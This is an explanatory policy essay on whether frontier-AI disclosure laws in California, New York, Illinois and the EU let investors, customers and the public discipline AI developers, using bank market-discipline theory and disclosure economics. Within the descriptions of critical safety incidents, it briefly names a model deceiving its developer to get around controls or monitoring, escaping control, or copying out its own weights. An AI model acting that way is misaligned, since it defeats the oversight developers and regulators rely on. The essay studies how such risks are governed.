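# Whether mandated public disclosure can let outsiders discipline frontier AI developers

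## How public disclosure is meant to discipline a company, and what AI developers must publish

Under mandated disclosure, a government makes companies publish facts about themselves and relies on other people to act on those facts. Banks have worked under such rules for about two decades. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed disclosure laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws make the largest developers disclose how they manage severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. One hope is that outsiders (investors, customers, insurers, journalists, researchers, campaigners and the public) will read what developers publish and press careless ones to be safer.

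Disclosure is the main duty in US state law, largely because legislators gave up the alternatives. California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, adopt safety protocols before training began and undergo annual independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The new law mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report certain incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), called this "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic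 risks, but the committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

New York did the same within months. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no such ban and closely follows California's law. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026, and went further than the other two by adding annual audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call significant in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

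CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Congress is considering its own bills but has passed none. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes California's approach as a belief that disclosure can provide information for later policy. This aim is more modest than letting outsiders discipline developers, and a disclosure law could inform policy without producing that discipline. SB 53's findings are more ambitious and list accountability, competition and public trust among the things that greater transparency can advance.

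### How a bondholder disciplines a bank

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets. Its owners have funded $10 billion of that with capital, which belongs to them and absorbs losses first. The bank owes $70 billion to depositors and the other $20 billion to bondholders. A state guarantee protects the depositors, but the bondholders are uninsured creditors who lose money if the bank fails, so they have a reason to watch it that the depositors lack.

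Supervisors compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets. Every type of asset has a risk weight, the percentage at which it counts in the calculation, and safer assets count for less. Suppose that home loans count at 50% and business loans at 100%, and that a bank has $10 billion of capital, $60 billion of home loans and $40 billion of business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0.5 × 60 + 40 = $70 billion, and its capital ratio is 10/70, or 14.3%. If the managers then move $20 billion from home loans to business loans, risk-weighted assets rise to 0.5 × 40 + 60 = $80 billion and the ratio falls to 12.5%. The bank has become riskier, but it has broken no rule, because its ratio is still well above the 8% that the international Basel rules set as the basic minimum.

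A bondholder who sees this in the bank's published figures can demand a higher yield the next time the bank borrows. If all the bondholders demand one percentage point more, the bank's interest bill will rise by $200 million a year once it has replaced its old bonds. The managers may decide that the new loans are not worth the extra interest and sell some, or they may keep the loans and pay it. If the business loans earn two points more than the home loans did, the switch brings in an extra $400 million a year, and the bank is still $200 million ahead until some of those loans go bad.

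Economists who study banks call it monitoring when bondholders notice extra risk and charge for it, and influence when managers change course as a result. Researchers can observe monitoring fairly easily by checking whether yields rise with risk. Influence is much harder to establish, because they must show that managers reduced the risk and that they did so because of the yields rather than, for example, pressure from a bank supervisor. Likewise, a researcher who finds a hole in an AI developer's safety tests has monitored the company, but no one has influenced it if it still releases the model on the planned date with the planned safeguards.

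### Crockett's four conditions

In a speech at the Bank of England in May 2001, Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argued that four conditions must hold for market discipline to be fully effective in keeping finance stable (Crockett, 2001, *Market discipline and financial stability*). People in the market need enough information to reach a judgement, the ability to process it correctly, an incentive to act on what they have learned, and a means of acting.

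Crockett was not confident about any of the four. He thought information is chronically scarce because whoever produces it pays for it while everyone who reads it benefits, and because companies have the most to hide when the news is bad. He pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose troubles shook markets in 1998. The firms that traded with it had known very little about its exposures. This shortage of information is the standard argument for making disclosure compulsory, and the argument applies fairly easily to AI. A developer that reports an alarming test result is the only one embarrassed by it, while its competitors, its customers and the public all learn something.

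He also worried about whether investors would understand the risks, and not only because complicated risks are hard to describe simply. Past experience is a weak guide to future returns, people see what their theories lead them to expect, and their mistakes do not cancel out because they watch and copy one another. Incentives also encourage herding. An investor who bets against a boom can be right and still lose money or clients for years, and many contracts punish a fund manager less for failing along with everyone else than for failing alone. Badly designed safety nets weaken incentives further, because creditors have little reason to gather or use information if the state will absorb the losses.

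Crockett thought the means of discipline may work too late and then too hard. Funding costs may not rise early enough to stop a dangerous build-up, and borrowers who expect to pass the cost on may ignore the increase. Cutting the volume of lending works better but may also come late. When creditors finally act, they may all act at once and cause a bank run, a form of discipline that does little to make banks safer.

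He added a limit that applies even where all four conditions hold. Markets are reasonably good at ranking institutions against each other but bad at judging how much risk the whole system is carrying. The usual indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the top of a boom, when, with hindsight, the danger was greatest. Similarly, readers of AI developers' safety documents might work out which developer is the most careful without being able to tell whether its precautions are adequate.

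Despite this, Crockett wanted regulators to rely more on market discipline to compare institutions, and officials to pay more attention to risk across the system. He observed that supervisors have privileged access to information but no obvious advantage over markets in interpreting it.

### Pillar 3, the bank version

When Crockett spoke, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was rewriting the international rules on bank capital. The committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors, and national authorities turn its standards into law. It published the new rules, known as Basel II, in June 2004. The rules have three "pillars". Pillar 1 sets minimum capital requirements. Pillar 2 has supervisors review each bank's assessment of its own risks and ask for more capital where they see a need. Pillar 3, which the committee called market discipline, requires banks to publish information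 about their risks and capital so that creditors and investors can judge them.

The committee added Pillar 3 because Basel II allowed large banks to calculate many of their own risk weights with internal models. A bank that measures its own risk has an interest in understating it, and publication was supposed to expose the bank's figures to people with money at stake. AI developers are in a similar position today, since they design and run most of the tests on which their safety claims rest.

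Under Pillar 3, a bank publishes the amount and make-up of its capital, its risk-weighted assets by type of risk, the quality of its loans, and the methods it used to calculate these figures. Banks that use internal models for trading risk also report value at risk, their own estimate of the trading loss they will exceed on only a small, stated share of days. Early reports varied so much in form that readers struggled to compare them, and from 2015 the committee prescribed common tables for much of the content. Readers can now compare two banks' capital ratios more easily, though the models used to calculate them may still differ.

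AI disclosure has no equivalent of the capital ratio yet, because there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. US state law does not prescribe common tests either. Illinois comes closest to setting a shared format, by requiring developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form.

### System cards, safety frameworks and incident reports

Developers began publishing safety documents before any law required it, and the state laws build on that practice. The enacted text of *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, includes a finding that the major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

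A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The developer's own staff write the card, sometimes with contributions from outside testers. California requires developers to publish a minimum set of information, called a transparency report, which they may include in a system card. Smaller frontier developers must give only a web address, a way of contacting the company, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third parties took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own framework. It does not have to release the full assessments or the data behind them.

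All three states define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Developers need not report on bias, fraud by users or harm to children under these headings.

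A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It applies to the company as a whole rather than to a single model. Many of its commitments are conditional. For example, a company may commit not to release a model without certain safeguards if tests show that the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. California requires large developers to address ten topics, including how they set and test their danger thresholds, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, use third parties, respond to incidents, and handle risks from models they use internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, shows how such a document might look for a hypothetical developer.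 Its headings include monitoring after release, outside assessors, the division of responsibility inside the company, and the promotion of a healthy "risk culture".

An incident report describes a dangerous event or failure. The developer usually writes it and sends it to officials, but the state laws also let members of the public submit one, and developers sometimes publish their own voluntarily. The Californian form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The European version requires much more, including the chain of events, the resulting harm, the company's response and a root cause analysis.

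### What each law requires

New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's SB 53. The full text of the Illinois law, SB 315, is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones. These providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement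 Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
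| **Public** | Safety framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; redactions allowed | Same as California, plus an official list of large developers | Same as New York, plus a summary and redacted copy of each annual audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| **Officials only** | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
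| **Incident deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
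| **In effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The tenfold gap between the computing thresholds looks larger than its drafters wanted. The chairs of the group that wrote the Safety and Security chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the European threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it. A separate EU proposal to postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

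In the three states, a large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and failure to do so is a violation in itself. So is a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. These rules give disclosure some legal force without requiring an official to decide what counts as safe. They also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague, because a vague promise is hard to break. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

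Only large developers face fines in California and New York, and the fines are small for companies of that size. For a company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue line, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. RAISE originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut both by 90%. California's committee records the same cut, from $10 million to $1 million, late in the passage of SB 53. The European maximum rises with a company's turnover, so a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

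Only the attorney general in each state can sue for these penalties, so outsiders cannot collect them. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action under their acts, while California does not expressly bar one and allows employees to sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. An investor or customer who catches a developer breaking its framework can complain to the attorney general, complain publicly, or look for a claim under another law.

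What developers must report as a "critical safety incident" is also narrower than the phrase suggests. The three states use the same four categories:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

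In California, the theft of model weights is not a reportable incident unless someone is hurt. California's committee noted that late amendments had confined some categories to events that cause actual harm. The European list is broader and covers a serious cybersecurity breach that injures no one, even if the breach consists of a model copying out its own weights. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

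### How much stays with officials

The public sees two of the five kinds of document that SB 53 produces: frameworks and transparency reports. The other three (incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports) go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by filing a request. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal for submitting incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially, as its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains.

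The summaries of risk from internal use are the most important documents that the public doesn't get. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research doesn't have to publish one. It still has to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use in general, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. But it sends its assessment of the particular model, in summary, to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. (New York's office has to agree to any other schedule.) An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the legislature removed that requirement in September 2025, in the same set of changes that dropped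 independent audits.

The legislature said it made such reports confidential because releasing them could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. That is plainly right for some of the contents, since an account of how someone stole a model's weights could help another thief. But the law also keeps confidential the fact that an incident took place at a particular company, and the reason is weaker there. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with equivalents to follow in New York from 2028 and in Illinois by 2029. All of these reports will be anonymized and aggregated. Lawmakers may be able to learn from them whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers will not be able to use them to identify the developer with the worst record.

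Developers may redact the public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Illinois's audits follow the same pattern. The auditor can see unredacted material and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the act's disclosure section, including the company's own framework, and how good its internal controls are, but not whether the model is safe. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the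 audit within 30 days, and the state also receives the redacted copy.

The gap between what officials and the public see is even wider in Europe. A developer that has signed the Code gives its unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also sends the Office a full report on each model, in which only national security law can justify redactions. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. It must also include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it describes how the company plans to develop the model over the following six months. The public version is a summary without sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards,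 and the developer must publish it only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Under the Code, information can reach the public in one other way, through independent evaluators. Signatories agree to give these evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing the findings would increase the risk.

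Employees know things that aren't in any document, but the laws mostly direct them to officials too. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not protect them for telling a newspaper. Illinois has similar rules, and RAISE has no whistleblower provisions.

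The office that will administer RAISE, inside New York's Department of Financial Services, can by rule add to what developers must report or publish, without a new law from the legislature. The act gives information about critical safety incidents after they occur as one example. If the office used that power, outsiders could learn about an incident at a named company.

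## The case that publication itself changes developers' conduct

The designers of these laws believe that publishing even part of the material can make developers safer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, drew on their recommendations for SB 53. They argue that once developers publish their safety measures and someone else verifies them, a company that cuts corners will stand out and attract scrutiny, and they expect this to lead to a "race to the top" in safety. They think the public as well as officials should see the information, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have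 limited resources to look for themselves.

Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case on the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies publicly stressed uncertainty until lawsuits forced them to share what they knew. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI developers also know more about the risks of their products than anyone else does, and that secrecy about safety can lead to costly litigation as well as harm to the public. They do not accuse AI developers of having the same motives as the tobacco companies.

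This history is better evidence that concealment does harm than that compulsory publication prevents it. The first US tobacco regulation, in 1966, was a disclosure rule that required one mild sentence on each cigarette packet, and the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Bommasani and colleagues cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes, but in those cases governments told companies what to do, not just what to publish. Bommasani and colleagues also concede that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure, and they call it "necessary but insufficient" for consumers to make informed decisions.

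### How publication could make a developer safer

A developer may behave differently because it knows it will have to publish. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025), the hosts asked Wiener whether a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it had no safety policy. He agreed that it could, but said "there will be blowback" and predicted that few if any developers would try it. If he is right, the law changes conduct before anyone reads the disclosures, because managers who would otherwise have to admit a gap in their testing have a reason to fill it. Wiener presented this pressure as a substitute for the liability in SB 1047, which he could not get into law. He thinks enough people are watching that any developer that ignores its duties will attract public attention.

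Publication could also help safer developers win customers. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal from the company that develops the Claude models, argues that disclosure would let the public and policymakers tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, explain how that knowledge could affect sales. They describe the value of an AI investment to a customer with the formula

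RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the return might vary), and λ is how strongly the customer dislikes that uncertainty.

Suppose a company expects to make $10 million from using model A, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and $9 million from using model B, with a standard deviation of $1 million. If λ is 0.5, model A is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = $8 million and model B is worth 9 − 0.5 × 1 = $8.5 million, so the company should choose B. But it can only do so if it knows that B is less risky. If it assumes the two are equally risky, it will choose A for the higher return.

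The same formula shows two weaknesses in the argument. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that λ is low when a technology is fashionable. If λ falls to 0.2, model A is worth $9.2 million and model B only $8.8 million, so the riskier model wins even with full disclosure. The formula also counts only the customer's own gains and losses, unless someone deliberately adds other people's. If a model helps a terrorist start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be people who never bought the model. Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

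A price can change behavior when the person who pays it can reduce the risk. When insurance premiums rose, for example, owners of commercial buildings in the United States made improvements such as new roofs to negotiate better rates. In the terms used for bank discipline, insurers influenced the owners rather than just monitoring them. Insurers could influence AI developers or their customers in the same way if they knew enough to price the risk, but Moreira Tomei and colleagues say that the opacity of AI systems makes this very difficult.

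Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that people and institutions will not adopt AI if they do not trust it. This gives developers a shared interest in a good reputation, but it doesn't give any one of them a strong reason to be safer than its competitors, because a careless developer also benefits from public trust in AI.

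Developers can also learn from what their competitors publish. Anthropic argues that disclosure reveals the industry's best practices and helps set a baseline. Anthropic considers the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft similar to its own, although the similarity doesn't prove that anyone copied. Published weaknesses may be as useful as published safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a trick for getting around one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so several developers can fix a flaw that someone found in only one model.

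Competitors can copy bad practice too. If a developer's system card shows that it has stopped running an expensive test, its rivals may decide they can stop too. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, it warned that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back" both their safety work and their disclosure. SB 53 prevents much of the cutback in disclosure, but it doesn't prevent cutbacks in safety work, because a developer may still weaken its safety framework.

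Finally, outsiders and officials can hold a developer to what it has promised. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release, describes SB 53 as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law. At the bill's last committee hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored it, said that many companies had promised basic safety testing and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to that promise, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Anthropic's proposal would similarly have made it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it was following its own framework. An employee who exposed such a lie would be reporting a breach of the law, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

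Published promises may also matter in other lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues expect developers with suspect safety practices to be the most exposed to litigation, and think sound, verified practices could reduce a developer's exposure. Lawsuits can only create this incentive if developers can be held liable. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

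### Why developers have backed disclosure laws

Anthropic's 2025 proposal covered only the largest developers, with possible thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. These companies would publish a safety framework and system cards, and certify that they were following the framework. Anthropic opposed detailed government standards because methods of testing models go out of date within months. It wanted a law mainly so that developers could not withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

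Anthropic used the same reasoning when it endorsed SB 53. It said the bill would formalize what it and many other developers already did, and would create a level playing field. On this account, the law mainly stops developers from cutting back on those practices in future. That could be valuable, but it is very hard to observe, because nobody can count the system cards that companies would otherwise have stopped publishing. The endorsement is also weak evidence that the law changes conduct, because a company that already publishes a great deal gives up little by supporting a rule that binds its less open competitors.

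Anthropic was the only developer that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named as a supporter of SB 53 in September 2025. A year later, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had already listed public disclosure of risk assessments and their results among the essential elements of a state law, along with incident reporting and independent audits. He also wanted states to keep their laws similar so that developers wouldn't face a patchwork of rules.

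By then neither company was arguing for disclosure on its own. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) said that transparency "alone is not sufficient". It called for independent evaluators who publish their own reviews, penalties that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue, and some way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models.

Under the framework, developers would also publish much more than SB 53 requires. They would issue a risk report at least every six months that covers any internal models substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Someone who read only the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about overall risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information. If developers met that standard, outsiders would have most of the information they need to judge them.

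### Unravelling

If customers reward safety, developers should be willing to publish without a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981. It is known as unravelling because the companies in an industry give up their silence one at a time. It starts from buyers' suspicion that a seller who withholds information has something to hide. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart that shows one model costing less than another over its lifetime. A wary customer will wonder what the salesman has left off the chart.

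Suppose five developers have safety scores from 1 (the least safe) to 5 (the safest), and each is named after its score. Each developer knows its own score. Buyers know only the range, but they can check any score a developer publishes. Publishing is free, and a developer's sales rise by $10 million a year for every point buyers add to their estimate of its safety.

If nobody publishes, buyers treat every developer as average, with a score of 3. Developer 5 loses two points, or $20 million a year, so it publishes. The best score is then no longer among the silent developers, so buyers lower their estimate for the other four to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5. Developer 4 loses 1.5 points by staying silent, so it publishes too, and the process continues.

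| Scores still unpublished | What buyers assume about each silent developer | Next to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | Developer 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Developer 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | Developer 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Developer 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | Nobody needs to |

Developer 1 gains nothing by publishing its score, but buyers can work it out anyway. Every developer's score therefore becomes known without any government action.

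Sellers in real industries often do not disclose voluntarily in this way, and Dranove and Jin (2010) begin the theoretical part of their review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, by asking why. The US National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a 1998 requirement for restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades, which suggests that most restaurants did not expect to gain from showing them. AI developers had disclosed only part of what they knew before the state laws passed. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about their measures to reduce them.

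### Why some developers stay silent

One explanation is that publishing costs something. A developer has to pay staff to prepare the documents, and it may reveal secrets to competitors or give evidence to people who want to sue it. Suppose this costs $12 million a year. Developer 5 still publishes because it gains $20 million in sales, and Developer 4 does because it gains $15 million. Developer 3 would gain only $10 million by proving it is a 3 when buyers assume it is a 2, so it stays silent, and the process stops there. Buyers treat Developers 1, 2 and 3 all as 2s, which makes Developer 1 look safer than it is.

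Another economist, Ronald Dye, showed in 1985 that unravelling also stops if buyers cannot tell whether a seller has any information to disclose. Suppose publication is free again, but there are five more developers that never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Buyers correctly believe that these five would score 3 on average. Developers 5, 4 and 3 publish as before, which leaves seven silent developers with an average of (1 + 2 + 5 × 3) ÷ 7, or about 2.6. Developers 2 and 1 would lose by publishing their scores, so they stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them apart from the untested companies.

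This problem is probably common in AI, because the tests are new and an outsider often can't tell whether a developer skipped a test for a dangerous capability or ran it and disliked the result.

Unravelling also depends on buyers being suspicious of silence. Suppose buyers treat every silent developer as a 3, no matter how many others have published. Developers 4 and 5 will publish, but Developer 3 has no reason to, and Developers 1 and 2 are better off keeping quiet. For full unravelling, buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence at every step, and experimenters have tested whether people do.

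### What a mandate fixes

In these examples, the developers that stay silent are always the least safe ones, which outsiders most need to know about. This is the best economic argument for a mandate, because voluntary disclosure tends to come from the companies with the least to hide.

A mandate deals fairly well with the burden of publishing. Part of that burden comes from being more open than one's competitors, and a law that covers all developers removes that part. The rest remains, but developers can no longer avoid it by staying silent. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers already produce much of this information for their own use, and that they lose little by publishing what their competitors already know.

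A mandate is less effective when buyers do not know which developers ran a test. If the law makes every developer state whether it ran the test, Developers 1 and 2 can no longer pass as untested without lying. But buyers will then treat a company that says it did not test as if it had scored a 3, so a developer that expects to score a 1 would do better not to run the test. Only requiring the test would remove this incentive, and SB 53 does not prescribe any tests.

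A mandate also doesn't make people read disclosures critically. Buyers who would not have been suspicious of a developer's silence are helped by having a document, but they may be no more suspicious of a reassuring document. The California committee noted that system cards vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. Buyers in the example could compare developers on a single scale of 1 to 5, but if five developers report five different tests, even a careful buyer may be unable to rank them.

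A disclosure rule also can't make customers care about safety. The process depended on each point of safety being worth $10 million in sales. If a point is worth nothing, even a developer that has to publish a score of 1 has no commercial reason to improve.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss critics who fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change very little. Their answer is that journalists, researchers, campaigners and governments can use public information to hold companies to account, provided that there are clear standards and a plan for using what developers disclose. That is a reasonable answer, but SB 53 supplies the publication without the standards. Whether publication can still change what developers do depends on the answers to five questions:

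- Do developers report their risks accurately when they choose the tests and write up the results themselves?
- Do reports of incidents arrive early enough to prevent harm?
- Can outsiders understand what developers publish well enough to tell a careful developer from a careless one?
- Do customers, investors and other outsiders have a reason to act on catastrophic risk, and a means of acting that changes managers' decisions?
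- Does publication still work if officials do not check what developers write or enforce what they promise?

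## The case for official checking, and the case against relying on disclosure

Many supporters of disclosure doubt that publication alone can discipline developers, and want officials to check what developers write and act on what they find. Some critics think disclosure is the wrong tool for catastrophic risk because it is either too weak or itself harmful.

### Trust but verify

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue for official checking in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report written a year after SB 53 became law. They start from an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, a government that legislates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma because it produces evidence that later laws can use.

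This approach divides the work between developers and the state. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so under the law they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify developers' claims about the risks and how well the safeguards work. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. The developer chooses the test and can replace it when a better one appears. But someone outside the company must be able to check whether it ran the test and whether passing is meaningful evidence of safety.

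The slogan comes from the 2025 California report, which shares an author with the Carnegie report. That author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another Carnegie writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. The Carnegie report discloses both moves. Its writers know the law unusually well, but some now work for organizations that the law covers or that carry it out.

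Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but think California has more to do. The state still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

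Others think the law contains very little verification to build on. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from a US advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, so ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. The San Francisco Public Press also reported in September 2025 that the law gives the state no authority to review the passages that developers redact from their safety frameworks. Without a formal investigation, officials checking whether a company is following its framework may therefore have only the public version to work from.

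California has since begun to create a profession of AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 sets up a voluntary class of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend by mid-November how to make independent verification mandatory.

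### What only officials would see

A version of this view from before the state laws puts more weight on private reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Google DeepMind staff, proposes that developers send different information to different recipients. Only officials would learn about current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, computing power, data and training objectives. Officials, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, and the general public would have no role.

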